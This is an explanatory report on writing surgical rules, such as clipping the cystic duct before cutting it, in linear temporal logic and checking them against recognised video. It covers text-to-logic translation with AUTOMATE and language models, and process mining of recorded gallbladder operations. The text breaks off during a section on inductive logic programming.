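# Formal specification of surgical procedures from text and video, and its use in checking AI assistance in surgery

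## Operations, video recognition and temporal rules: the background

A formal specification of a surgical procedure is a set of rules about the operation, written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning so that a program can decide whether a recorded sequence of events obeys them. Many of the rules concern order. For example, a surgeon removing a gallbladder closes a small duct with clips before cutting it. Researchers translate rules like this from textbooks and guidelines into logic to test machine-learning systems that interpret surgical video, to constrain their output, or to warn a surgeon during an operation. The work combines surgical process modelling, which describes operations as structured sequences of events, with formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks whether a system has a stated property.

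### Phases, steps and actions

Laparoscopic cholecystectomy is the removal of the gallbladder through small incisions, using a camera and long instruments. The gallbladder, a pouch under the liver that stores bile, drains through the cystic duct and receives blood from the cystic artery. The surgeon clears the tissue around both, closes them with clips, cuts them, frees the gallbladder from the liver and takes it out in a bag. Surgeons in the United States perform more than 500,000 of these operations a year, including robot-assisted ones, according to *Systematic analysis of evaluation metrics for deep learning-based surgical phase recognition* (Özkurt, Bajraktari and Pott, 2026).

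Researchers divide an operation into levels. In the scheme of Özkurt and colleagues, "clipping and cutting" is a phase, clipping the cystic duct is a step within it, and placing the clip applier on the duct is an activity, the smallest unit. Other authors use different terms. The review *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* has four levels (phases, steps, tasks and actions) and gives a single cut of the scissors as an example of an action. Checking a rule about actions requires labels for actions, since labels for phases alone will often be too coarse.

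A surgical process model describes an operation as phases or steps and the allowed paths between them. Baxter and Jannin (2026), in *Hallucinations and constraints*, use "individual model" for the list of blocks performed in one operation and "generic model" for a diagram of which blocks may follow which in a type of operation. Other researchers compute the generic model as a kind of average of individual models. Mayer, Meuschke and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive visual exploration of surgical process data*, trace this usage to earlier work. Because such an average describes the usual course of an operation, a departure from it is not necessarily an error.

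A generic model can be normative, covering good or standard practice, or descriptive, covering all the reasonable ways an operation can go. The two differ widely for gallbladder removal. Özkurt and colleagues note that surgeons have not fully standardised the operation, and that severe inflammation or scarred tissue can make it much more complex. A normative model might contain a single path from dissection through clipping to cutting, while a descriptive model also needs paths for patients in whom the surgeon cannot safely reach the duct.

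### The critical view of safety

The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, lies close to the cystic duct, and a surgeon who mistakes one for the other may cut the wrong one. Bile duct injuries often result from misidentifying the anatomy in this way, according to the American College of Surgeons. It cites an expert estimate that only about half of all patients have typical anatomy in this region. Injured patients may need repeated interventions and face higher mortality, according to the *safe cholecystectomy multi society practice guideline* from the surgical society SAGES.

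The critical view of safety is the anatomy that a surgeon should expose before clipping and cutting anything. The surgeon Steven Strasberg proposed it, and *Cholec80-CVS*, a dataset of gallbladder operations with assessments of the view, lists its criteria:

- Only two structures connect to the gallbladder, and both are clearly visible.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver, so that the surface behind it (the cystic plate) shows.
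- The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the underside of the liver, is completely clear of tissue.

If exactly two structures run into the gallbladder and nothing is hidden behind them, they should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. According to *When Critical View of Safety Fails*, the view counts as the gold standard for this approach to the operation, although no strong evidence shows it is better than other mental guides to safe dissection.

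Sometimes inflammation prevents the surgeon from getting the view. The American College of Surgeons then advises changing the approach, preferably to a subtotal cholecystectomy, in which the surgeon removes only part of the gallbladder. The surgeon may also end the operation without removing anything. Any rule about clipping and cutting must also give the right result for these patients.

### What a recogniser takes in and puts out

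A recogniser is a machine-learning model that labels surgical video. Researchers train it on videos that people have already labelled. The best-known dataset for gallbladder surgery is Cholec80, from the University of Strasbourg. It contains 80 videos at 25 frames per second, with the surgical phase and the visible instruments labelled frame by frame. At that rate, a 40-minute operation yields 60,000 frames.

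Baxter and Jannin define a recogniser as a model that assigns zero or more labels from a finite set to each instant. A label may name a tool in view, a visible anatomical structure or the task under way. For phases, the model usually scores every candidate and keeps the highest-scoring one. An online recogniser runs during the operation and uses only the frames so far, while an offline recogniser runs on the finished video and can use later frames to help label earlier ones.

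The labels are estimates, and one common fault is jitter, which *DSTED*, a paper on stabilising phase recognition, describes as erratic changes of phase between neighbouring frames that look almost the same. The choice of labels also limits which rules can be checked. If a recogniser outputs only "clipping and cutting" as a phase, a program cannot determine from that label whether the clip came before the cut. Instrument labels are more informative, but a clip applier in the picture does not establish that a clip is on the duct.

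### Propositions, traces and temporal operators

A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the surgeon is cutting the cystic duct", or *cut* for short. A trace lists, in order, the propositions that are true at each moment of one operation. A human annotator or a recogniser can supply the trace.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →) so that a formula can refer to later moments in the trace. Two of the examples below, the distance to the aorta and the direction of stitching, come from *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to warn surgeons during robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus.

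| Operator | True at a moment if | Surgical sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, always | the condition holds now and at every later moment | The tool stays more than a distance d from the aorta | G(distance > d) |
| F, eventually | the condition holds now or at some later moment | The gallbladder ends up in the bag | F bagged |
| X, next | a next moment exists and the condition holds there | The surgeon is cutting at the next moment | X cut |
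| U, until | the second condition holds now or later, and the first holds at every moment before that | The tool keeps moving along the wound until the surgeon has tied the knot | forward U knot_tied |
| W, weak until | U holds, or the first condition holds to the end | No cutting before clipping | (not cut) W clip |

Operators can nest. G(bleeding → F controlled) means that whenever bleeding occurs, the surgeon has it under control at that moment or later. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first moment.

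Classical LTL applies to sequences that never end. Operations do end, so researchers use a variant for finite traces, LTLf, whose formulas look the same but sometimes have a different meaning. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions. At the last moment of a trace, every formula that begins with X is false because there is no next moment, so "X cut" and "X (not cut)" are both false. A second operator, weak next, means "if there is a next moment, the condition holds there".

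A larger change occurs when G and F are combined. On an endless trace, G F clear_view means that the camera view becomes clear again and again. On a finite trace, it means only that the view is clear at the last moment. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives this equivalence for all formulas of this form. Anyone who takes a rule from an LTL textbook has to check for such changes in meaning. The recording also has to end when the operation ends. If the camera stops early, F bagged is false even if the surgeon bags the gallbladder a minute later.

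### Clip before cut, worked through

Here are two operations of eight moments each, with one label per moment. In one the surgeon completes the removal. In the other the surgeon cannot expose the critical view, looks over the field once more and withdraws.

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | dissect | dissect | view | clip | clip | inspect | cut | cut |
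| Abandoned | dissect | dissect | dissect | dissect | dissect | inspect | withdraw | withdraw |

The rule "no cutting before clipping" can be written as (not cut) W clip. In the completed operation, the first clip comes at moment 3 and *cut* is false at moments 0, 1 and 2, so the formula is true. In the abandoned operation, no clip ever comes, but *cut* is false throughout, which is enough to satisfy W, so the formula is true there too, as it should be.

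If the rule is written instead as (not cut) U clip, the completed operation still passes, for the same reason as before. The abandoned one fails, because U is true only if a clip occurs at some point in the trace. The program reports a violation even though the surgeon cut nothing and stopped for a good reason.

The cause is that p U q is equivalent to (p W q) and F q, which combines a prohibition with an obligation. "No cutting before clipping" contains only the prohibition, so the standard catalogue of such formulas, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, uses W in its entry for precedence. Using U instead is an easy mistake to make. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread LTL, has a separate category for answers that confuse the two operators. The mistake would not show up in a set of completed operations, because U and W agree wherever a clip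 occurs.

The W formula is also true if clip and cut begin at the same moment, which can happen when a program samples the video once per second. The formula (not cut) W (clip and not cut) requires the clip to begin strictly before the cut.

### Precedence and adjacency

(not cut) W clip is a precedence rule, which allows the cut at any time after the first clip. An adjacency rule is stricter. In the form that Baxter and Jannin call PRECEDES, every uninterrupted block of B must have a moment of A directly before it. With *clip* for A and *cut* for B, the completed operation breaks the adjacency rule, because its only block of cutting starts at moment 6 and the surgeon was inspecting the clips at moment 5. Inspecting the clips before an irreversible cut is not bad surgery, and the same trace satisfies the precedence rule.

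Andreoni and colleagues list a pattern named chain precedence, G(X B → A), which requires an A immediately before every moment of B. This is too strict for the adjacency rule when cutting lasts two moments, because the moment before the second *cut* is itself a *cut*. For blocks of continuous cutting, the rule is (not cut) and G(X cut → (clip or cut)). The opening "not cut" rules out traces that start with cutting, where there is no earlier moment to check.

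Even specialists can misapply temporal rules. Baxter and Jannin say the string AAABBABB breaks the rule "A PRECEDES B" because it contains a B followed by an A. Under their own definition, the string satisfies the rule, since both blocks of B come directly after an A. The sequence BA would break a different rule, that no A may follow a B.

Adjacency suits labels that fill the whole timeline, such as phases, where one block begins as another ends. Baxter and Jannin apply it to the phases of a robot-assisted hysterectomy (removal of the uterus). It fits individual actions badly. For example, a surgeon has to exchange the clip applier for scissors, and at 25 frames per second the exchange alone leaves many frames between the last *clip* and the first *cut*.

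### A rule as a finite-state machine

A program can check a trace against a formula by turning the formula into a finite-state machine, which has a finite number of states and may change state at each moment of the trace. Every LTLf formula has a machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) lists the machine's parts: the set of possible inputs, the states, the start state, the transitions, and the accepting states, where a trace must end to be accepted.

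The machine for (not cut) W clip needs three states.

| State | Moment with *clip* | Moment with *cut* but no *clip* | Moment with neither | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | go to Cleared | go to Broken | stay | yes |
| Cleared | stay | stay | stay | yes |
| Broken | stay | stay | stay | no |

On the completed operation, the machine stays in Waiting through moments 0 to 2, moves to Cleared at moment 3 and remains there. On the abandoned operation, it never leaves Waiting, which is an accepting state, so that trace passes.

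The machine for (not cut) U clip has the same states and transitions. It differs only in the last column, where Waiting is no longer accepting, so the abandoned operation, which ends there, fails the rule. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) likewise distinguishes the two operators only by how they treat the final time step. During an operation that step has not yet arrived, so a machine in Waiting cannot give a final verdict. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four verdicts instead of two for traces still in progress.

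The adjacency rule also needs three states, but permission to cut can lapse. After a moment of *clip* or *cut*, cutting is allowed in the next moment. After a moment with neither, the machine returns to a state where cutting would break the rule. In the precedence machine, a single clip leads to Cleared, and cutting stays permitted for the rest of the operation.

### Rules, recogniser and conduct

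When the machine reports a violation, the surgeon may have cut too early, the recogniser may have mislabelled the video, or the rule may be wrong. A mislabelled video or a wrong rule can also make the machine miss a violation.

If the recogniser misses the clips at moments 3 and 4 of the completed operation, the machine is still in Waiting when the surgeon cuts, and it goes to Broken although the surgeon did everything in order. The opposite error is worse. If even one frame among tens of thousands is wrongly labelled *clip*, the machine moves to Cleared and will accept a later cut made with no clip in place. Andreoni and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a factory rule against packaging a product before its inspection, where misread images make a forbidden sequence look compliant.

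A rule can be wrong because its author chose the wrong operator, as with U above, or because it omits a legitimate course of events. Baxter and Jannin raise the second problem for normative rules. If an operation does not go to plan, the system may remain bound to rules that no longer apply, and it becomes unclear whether the surgeon who deviated or the people who designed the rules are responsible.

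A rule can also be correct but too weak to catch a serious error. A surgeon who mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct will clip it and then cut it, in the correct order. If *clip* and *cut* refer only to "a duct", the trace satisfies the formula even though the patient has suffered the injury that the critical view is meant to prevent. Naming the cystic duct in the propositions shifts the difficulty to the recogniser, which must then identify the structure that the surgeon misidentified.

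Engineers distinguish validation, which checks that the rules express what clinicians need, from verification, which checks that a system obeys the rules as written. A monitor built from (not cut) U clip could pass verification and still report a violation after every operation abandoned before clipping. The fault is in the rule, and finding it requires someone who knows that surgeons sometimes abandon an operation.

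### From source to rule to check

A rule comes from a text, from recordings of operations or from asking surgeons. Its author chooses the propositions and writes the formula, and a program builds the machine from the formula. An annotator or a recogniser then supplies a trace, and the machine returns a verdict.

Each of these steps can change the content. Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy*, a summary of guideline recommendations, suggests that surgeons pause briefly before clipping or cutting to confirm mentally that they have achieved the critical view. It labels this as expert opinion, with insufficient evidence for a recommendation. *Anatomical Schemata Revealed by the Critical View of Safety Approach* gives a firmer rule that the surgeon may close off the duct and artery only after meeting all three criteria.

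Either source could lead to the formula (not (clip or cut)) W view. This formula does not distinguish a suggestion from a requirement. It is also true as soon as *view* has held at a single moment, even if blood covers the field by the time the surgeon applies the clip. *View* can represent only the three criteria as they appear on camera. The guideline's pause is for the surgeon's own confirmation, which has no label in the video.

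## Turning surgical text into temporal rules

Programmers have been writing clinical guidelines as executable rules for decades. Early languages such as Arden Syntax and PROforma ran decision rules on structured patient data, according to *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026). People had to translate the guidelines by hand, and no automatic method for free-text guidelines is widely used yet, according to *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026).

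Surgical textbooks mostly describe actions in order, which suits temporal logic better than decision rules. *Mapping natural language procedures descriptions to linear temporal logic templates* (Bombieri, Meli and colleagues, 2023) presents AUTOMATE, a University of Verona program that translates such descriptions into LTL templates, which are formulas with some parts still in English. The program is meant to help programmers write plans for surgical robots, so its formulas specify what a robot should do next, whereas a monitor needs formulas that separate acceptable operations from unacceptable ones.

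### The AUTOMATE pipeline

AUTOMATE accepts only a restricted English, in which conditions must use "if" or "in case", sequences "then" or "once", and loops "until" and "repeat". The team chose these words by counting expressions in real surgical texts. Bombieri's doctoral thesis, *Automatic extraction of robotic surgery actions from text and kinematic data* (2023), reports that about 67% of the expressions for sequence use "then" and 13% use "once". "After" (8%), "when" (6%) and "before" (5%) fell below the 10% cut-off, so they are not allowed in the input texts. This excludes the most natural way to write the rule that a surgeon clips before cutting.

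The table shows a short example instruction, written for this report, at each stage: "The cystic duct lies near the common bile duct. Once the critical view is visible, the surgeon uses the clip applier to clip the cystic duct."

| Stage | What the program does | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence detection | Keeps sentences that describe an action by the surgeon or robot | Drops the first sentence, keeps the second |
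| Part-of-speech tagging | Labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then picks the main verb by fixed rules | Verbs: "is", "uses", "clip". Main verb: "clip" |
| Semantic role labelling | Marks who does what to what, and when or under what condition | Doer: the surgeon. Object: the cystic duct. Time: "Once the critical view is visible" |
| Instrument search | Looks for known instruments in the rest of the sentence | The clip applier |
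| Connector recognition | Searches the time and condition phrases for the permitted words | "Once" |
| Template filling | Replaces each connector with a logical operator | the critical view is visible → X clip(clip applier, cystic duct) |

The rules for finding the main verb discard "uses", which only introduces the action, and "is", which belongs to the time phrase. Role labels matter because an instrument's name does not always show how it is being used. In "The surgeon uses the first arm to grasp scissors", the scissors are the object of the action, and the label prevents AUTOMATE from treating them as the tool. The program replaces a pronoun with the nearest earlier phrase that has the same role. Bombieri and colleagues expect this shortcut to fail in more complex texts.

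The last stage uses a fixed mapping in which "if" and "otherwise" become implications, "then" and "once" become X (next), and "until" becomes U. Bombieri and colleagues give no template for a clause that starts with "once", so the last row of the table shows the result of applying their mapping to the example.

The template still contains an English phrase, so a programmer has to define a proposition for it, perhaps using an existing ontology (a structured vocabulary of the field). If *view* stands for the phrase, *clip* stands for the action, and the rule applies throughout the operation, the finished formula is G(view → X clip). It means that whenever the critical view is visible, the surgeon is clipping at the next moment.

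This formula would be a poor check on a surgeon. Like an adjacency rule, it forbids pausing for inspection. A surgeon who clips the duct without ever exposing the view also satisfies it, because the rule applies only when *view* holds. The intended rule was probably the precedence rule (not clip) W view.

A robot's planner can use the "next" operator, X, because each step of its plan is one action and it can always schedule the next action immediately. In a video at 25 frames per second, however, X refers to the next frame, 40 milliseconds later.

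### What the AUTOMATE experiments measured

Bombieri and colleagues tested AUTOMATE on two standard training tasks for surgical robots. In peg transfer, two robot arms move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. In tissue retraction, an arm lifts a flap of fatty tissue to expose a region of interest, such as a tumour. The team wrote two texts for each task in the restricted English, one with the robot as the subject and one with the surgeon. AUTOMATE extracted the same LTL relations from both texts for each task.

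The team then encoded the templates in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver searches for a plan that obeys all the rules. For comparison, an expert programmer directly wrote a program for each task. For each task, both programs ran in simulation from 100 random starting situations.

| Measure | Program from text | Program by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Peg transfer, successful runs | 100% | 100% |
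| Tissue retraction, successful runs | 94% | 98% |
| Average share of the region exposed in successful retractions | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Growth of planning time with plan length in peg transfer | linear | quadratic |

A retraction counted as successful if it exposed at least 70% of the region. The program from text also planned retractions slightly faster at every problem size. Bombieri and colleagues attribute the speed to its more compact rules. The text links actions directly, while the expert's program separately describes each action's effect and the conditions for the next one.

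These figures don't measure how accurate the formulas are. The 100 starting situations show that one set of rules works for different positions of rings and tissue, but there were still only four texts. A planner can also succeed with a rule that is too strict for a monitor, as with X above. A programmer had to complete the templates by hand, so the results reflect the programmer's work as well as AUTOMATE's.

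One of the peg-transfer texts shows that such work can matter. It has the robot repeat the procedure "until all visible rings are not on the same-colored pegs". At the start no ring is on its matching peg, so the stopping condition, taken literally, already holds. Every simulated run ended with the rings in the right place, so the executable program presumably contained the intended goal instead of the written one.

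### Scores on real textbook prose

Bombieri's thesis measures two of the stages on unrestricted text. For sentence detection, he collected 2,250 sentences from descriptions of 28 robot-assisted operations and labelled about 68% of them as procedural. His best classifier used SurgicBERTa, a language model he adapted to surgical books and papers. It recognised 94.5% of the procedural sentences but also wrongly classified 23.8% of the others as procedural.

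Role labelling is harder. A procedural sentence in these texts averages 21 words and punctuation marks and contains more than two verbs. General English resources also cover surgical vocabulary poorly. Bombieri compared 252 surgical words, mostly verbs, with PropBank, a standard catalogue of verb meanings and the roles that go with them. PropBank lacked 24 of the words, the surgical meaning of 22, and at least one necessary role for another 63. Ordinary-looking words also cause some errors. A program not trained on surgical text may read "running" in "running suture", a stitching technique, as a form of the verb "to run".

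Annotators marked the roles in 1,559 sentences to train a better labeller. This took 450 hours, including the annotators' training and supervision. Bombieri scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds.

| What the model had to label | General English model, no surgical examples | SurgicBERTa, trained on surgical examples |
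|---|---|---|
| All roles | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| All roles, with the right meaning of the verb | 0.534 | 0.732 |
| Time phrases | 0.845 | 0.865 |
| Adverbial phrases, including most conditions | 0.574 | 0.520 |

All these scores are for text in which someone had already marked the verbs. Training on surgical text improved results overall but not for adverbial phrases, which include most "if" and "otherwise" clauses. A pipeline built on such a labeller would therefore find the order of events much more reliably than the conditions that change it, which is a serious weakness for a descriptive model of an operation.

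AUTOMATE used a general English model for role labelling because SurgicBERTa did not exist when the work began. Bombieri leaves combining AUTOMATE with SurgicBERTa to later research, so the planning results from the restricted texts do not apply to ordinary textbook prose.

### Order words with two readings

Even with perfect labels, a fixed mapping from words to operators works only if each word has one meaning, and several common words have more than one. Each instruction below can be translated into two formulas, and the trace in the last column satisfies the first but violates the second.

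| Instruction | First formula | Second formula | Trace that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| After clipping the duct, the surgeon cuts it. | (not cut) W clip | G(clip → F cut) | dissect, clip, inspect, withdraw |
| Once the critical view is visible, the surgeon clips the duct. | (not clip) W view | G(view → X clip) | dissect, view, inspect, clip |
| The surgeon clips the duct unless it is too wide. | G(not wide) → F clip | The first formula, and also F wide → G(not clip) | dissect, wide, clip, cut |
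| If necessary, the surgeon adds an extra clip. | (not extra) W need | G(need → F extra) | dissect, clip, need, cut |

For "after", the first formula forbids cutting before clipping, while the second requires a cut at some point after every clip. The surgeon in the trace clips the duct, looks again and stops, perhaps after noticing that it is the wrong duct. This satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The trace "cut, clip, cut" violates the first formula, because the surgeon cuts before clipping, but satisfies the second.

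"Once" can mean "only after" or "as soon as", but AUTOMATE always maps it to "as soon as". That meaning roughly fits an instruction to stop a bleed once it appears, but even there the X operator would require a reaction within a single frame.

The word "unless" can leave unclear what should happen in the exceptional case. The first formula requires a clip on a duct of normal width and allows the surgeon to do anything with a wide one. The second also forbids clipping a wide duct, which makes sense if a clip might not close it completely. Some logic textbooks call the W operator "unless", which can lead to a worse translation, clip W wide. That formula requires the surgeon to be clipping at every moment until the duct turns out to be wide.

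"If necessary" can mean that an extra clip is allowed only when it is needed, or that one is required whenever it is needed. It can also simply permit the clip, in which case no formula follows from it.

As with U and W, operations that went to plan will not reveal a wrong choice, because the sequence dissect, view, clip, cut satisfies all eight formulas. Detecting one takes unusual traces like those in the table, which a surgeon can judge without reading any logic.

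### Language models as translators

Large language models accept text without AUTOMATE's restrictions. In recent clinical examples, researchers use them to produce decision rules. *MedGuideX* (2026) turns each recommendation in a guideline into a decision tree that maps facts about a patient, such as being 65 or over, to the prescribed action. The tree cannot express the order of steps, for example that clipping comes before cutting. Most experiments on translating text into temporal logic cover other subjects, including traffic lights and warehouses.

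These experiments differ in how they decide whether a translation is correct. The strictest method requires the translation to be identical to a reference formula written by a person. If the reference is (not cut) W clip, this method rejects G(not cut) or ((not cut) U clip), even though the two formulas mean the same thing. A program can instead test logical equivalence, meaning that both formulas are true of exactly the same traces. That works only if the two formulas use the same propositions. If the reference contains *cut* and the model's formula contains *divide_duct*, someone first has to establish that they mean the same thing.

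*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) avoids a formal test for this reason. It translates text into a related logic that describes what a group of agents can bring about. When a translation does not match the reference exactly, a second language model judges whether the two have the same meaning. For some requirements, the judge also checks that every admissible reading appears, which would suit sentences like those in the table above. However, the judging model could misread an operator in the same way as the translating model.

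Human review is slower. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) formalised 15 requirements by hand and used the results as a guide when reviewing the models' formulas, which were judged by meaning instead of wording. With only 15 requirements, one error changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

Published error rates depend heavily on whether the propositions are scored. *GinSign* (2025) reports two scores for each system, one for logical structure alone and one that also requires every proposition to refer to the right thing. NL2TL, an earlier system, replaces the concrete statements in a sentence with placeholders before translating it. NL2LTL prompts a general model, here GPT-4.1.

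| Field | NL2TL, structure right | NL2TL, propositions also right | GPT-4.1, structure right | GPT-4.1, propositions also right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 98.7% | 60.1% | 43.6% | 38.4% |
| Search and rescue | 95.0% | 54.4% | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| Warehouse | 99.0% | 46.2% | 42.6% | 26.2% |

NL2TL gets the structure of almost every formula right, but 40% to 54% of its finished formulas are wrong because they contain at least one wrong proposition. In surgery, a formula with this kind of mistake could name the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct, and it would still look correct because its operators would be in the right places.

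*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports even higher error rates on its own test set. Given five worked examples, GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula for 14.7% of the requirements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 15.4%. The most common fault was again in the propositions, where the models used names that did not match the supplied list or invented new ones. The examples raised the share of GPT-4o's formulas with valid syntax from 67.4% to 78.2%, but most of the valid formulas still had the wrong meaning. Both models date from 2024 and served as baselines for a competing method, so newer models may do much better. They would still have to choose between the readings of "after", and scoring against a single reference formula counts one reading as an error even when the sentence allows both.

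### What surgical texts leave out

Textbook authors write for surgeons, so they leave out details that their readers can fill in. Bombieri's collection includes the sentence "The peritoneum is then incised" (the peritoneum is the lining of the abdomen). It does not specify who makes the incision or with what instrument, and "then" refers to whatever the previous sentence described. A passage on kidney surgery includes the instruction to introduce the sutures, but leaves out the steps of grasping the needle, bringing it to the tissue and inserting it point first. Bombieri calls this missing knowledge commonsense, some of it surgical and some general. Text like this may support a rule about phases, but a rule about single actions needs another source.

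According to Bombieri and colleagues, surgical texts also leave out many exceptions, usually describing only the standard procedure and its most common variants. Even the peg transfer text does not cover the case where a blue ring starts on the red peg while a red ring occupies the blue peg. Sentence detection can remove exceptions that the text does include, because Bombieri's labelling rules count a sentence about an exceptional event as non-procedural if it mentions no action by the surgeon. For example, the program would drop "Severe inflammation may hide the cystic duct". If the next sentence were "The surgeon then removes only part of the gallbladder", the program would keep the action without the reason for it. Bombieri and colleagues propose combining rules from text with rules learned from recorded operations.

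The wording of a surgical text partly shows whether a step is required or recommended. SurgicBERTa detects words such as "must", "can" and "may" with an F1 of 0.994, but AUTOMATE's templates have no slot for them, so "the surgeon must clip the duct" and "the surgeon may clip the duct" lead to the same action. Adding a slot would not fully solve the problem, because textbooks often describe a required step in the plain present tense, and guidelines may state the strength of the evidence in a separate note, as with the pause before clipping that rests on expert opinion. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* lists traceability, a clear link between the text and the formal rule, among the properties a translation should have. With that link, a reviewer can at least check the source to see how strong the instruction was meant to be.

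Some words match nothing that a camera can see. "Necessary" refers to a judgement by the surgeon. The kidney passage tells the surgeon to leave the sutures near the operative field, without saying how near. Bombieri and colleagues' retraction text contains a more precise example. The arm lifts the tissue until it reaches a maximum height or a maximum force, or until the region of interest is visible, and AUTOMATE translates this as

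raise U (maximum height or maximum force or region visible)

A robot can measure force, but ordinary surgical video does not record it. Suppose a surgeon stops lifting because the tissue is about to tear. In a trace made from video alone, the lifting ends without any of the three conditions becoming true, so the formula fails and a monitor would report a violation even though the surgeon followed the instruction. To avoid this, whoever writes the rule has to add a force sensor or leave the end of the lifting unchecked.

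## Deriving rules from video and recorded operations

Recordings of operations show the pauses, repetitions and deviations that textbook authors leave out. To derive rules from them, researchers turn each video into a list of labelled events and collect the lists in an event log. They then use a program to search the log for regularities, a method called process mining.

### From video to event log

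An event log is a table with one row per event. *Process-Oriented Feedback through Process Mining for Surgical Procedures in Medical Training* covers trainees placing a catheter in a large vein. Each row of its log gives the video, the activity, and the activity's start and end times to the second. The log also records whether the performer was a student or an expert and whether the procedure succeeded. The rows from one video, in time order, form a trace. The trace has one entry per event, so the operator X refers to the next event, not the next frame.

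People usually supply the labels, which takes a lot of time. *All Eyes on the Workflow* (Pegoraro, Seng and colleagues, 2026) presents SnapLog, a general method that needs fewer than 20 labelled examples. It converts every frame into a vector, compares all frames with each other, and forms segments from frames that look alike and lie close together in time. It merges any segment below a minimum length into a neighbouring one, and a small classifier then names each segment. In surgery, the minimum length would need to be chosen carefully, because a single cut with the scissors could be merged into a neighbouring segment.

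SnapLog can also keep the probability of each label. If a segment is a clip with probability 0.6 and a cut with probability 0.4, the log keeps both labels and their probabilities. A program checking "clip before cut" would then have to return a probability instead of a yes or no.

### Fifty gallbladder operations as a process map

Wang, Augusto and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Simulation of Surgical Procedures with an Application to Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, built an event log from CholecT50, a set of 50 annotated gallbladder operations recorded in Strasbourg. Its annotators labelled one frame per second with up to three triplets of instrument, verb and target, such as "scissors, cut, cystic duct". The team simplified the log in five steps:

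1. Replace the label of an idle instrument with what the same instrument did before or afterwards.
2. Merge neighbouring rows if the gestures in one include those in the other.
3. Delete supporting gestures, namely grasping, retracting, suction and irrigation, but keep grasping the specimen bag.
4. Delete the instrument and keep the verb and target.
5. Group gestures that repeat in loops.

These steps change which rules a miner can find. In one published excerpt, the surgeon stops coagulating at 25:39 and only holds the gallbladder until cutting starts at 25:44. In the simplified log, coagulation continues through 25:43, right up to the cut, so a miner could find an adjacency rule that the surgeon did not follow. Deleting suction and irrigation also removes a possible sign of bleeding, because surgeons use both to clear blood. Wang and colleagues developed the steps with surgeons but have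 not evaluated them quantitatively.

The team then used the program Disco to draw a process map, with a box for each gesture and arrows to the gestures that directly follow it. Disco can hide rare gestures and arrows. On the advice of surgeons at a Paris hospital, the team chose a map that shows 11 of the 50 gestures in the simplified log.

| Measure | Chosen map | More detailed map | Map from the raw log |
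|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | 11 | 25 | 143 |
| Arrows | 18 | 47 | 227 |
| Fitness by replay: how well the map reproduces the recorded operations | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Fitness by alignment: how little a recorded operation must change to fit the map | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Generalisation: how well the map should cover plausible new operations | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

In the paper's table, the raw log's map scores lower than the chosen map only on replay fitness. The other scores are identical, which may be a copying error, because the text describes the raw log's map as much worse on fitness, precision, simplicity and generalisation.

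Wang and colleagues also report that the chosen map agrees perfectly with the workflow expert surgeons recommend. It contains all ten recommended gestures and one more, coagulating the liver while packing the gallbladder. Surgeons had also chosen how much detail the map should show, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

The team also tested the maps by simulating 1,000 operations from each. Operations simulated from the chosen map lasted 33.0 minutes on average, compared with 33.7 in the real log, and the difference was not statistically significant. But their durations varied far more, with a standard deviation of 28.1 minutes compared with 10.3 for the real operations.

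Labelling also affects whether the traces in the log satisfy a rule. "Pack gallbladder" occurs 0.4 times per operation on average, so most of the 50 traces do not contain it. If *bagged* depended on that label, the rule F bagged would fail on those traces, although the surgeons presumably did remove the gallbladders.

A process map also cannot reliably express a precedence rule, because the permitted next steps depend only on the current one. Suppose one surgeon clips, inspects and cuts, and another inspects, clips and cuts. Both operations satisfy (not cut) W clip. But the map has arrows from the start to *inspect* and from *inspect* to *cut*, so it also permits an operation in which the surgeon inspects and then cuts without clipping.

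### Learning logical rules from annotations

Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for explicit logical rules that fit a set of examples and known background facts. In *Inductive learning of the surgical workflow model through video annotations*, Nakawala, De Momi and colleagues used ILP to learn 18 rules about thoracentesis, the draining of fluid from around the lungs. Their later study, *Toward a Neural-Symbolic Framework for Automated Workflow Analysis in Surgery* (2020), combined ILP with neural networks to analyse the workflow of robot-assisted partial nephrectomy, in which a surgeon removes a tumour from the kidney.

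The team annotated nine videos, averaging 82 minutes, with phases, steps, instruments, anatomy and actions, and these annotations supplied the background facts. One network recognised the current step and another predicted the next. Correct predictions became examples such as hasNextStep(mobilisation, dissection), which means that dissection follows mobilisation (freeing the kidney from the surrounding tissue).

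From such an example, the ILP program Aleph first builds the most specific rule that the facts allow. For the step after mobilisation, called A, the paper gives a rule that amounts to this:

*A follows mobilisation if the surgeon dissects and cuts in A; A uses curved scissors, bipolar forceps, a suction device and a clip applier; A belongs to the phase "hilum dissection"; and the step before A is mobilisation.*

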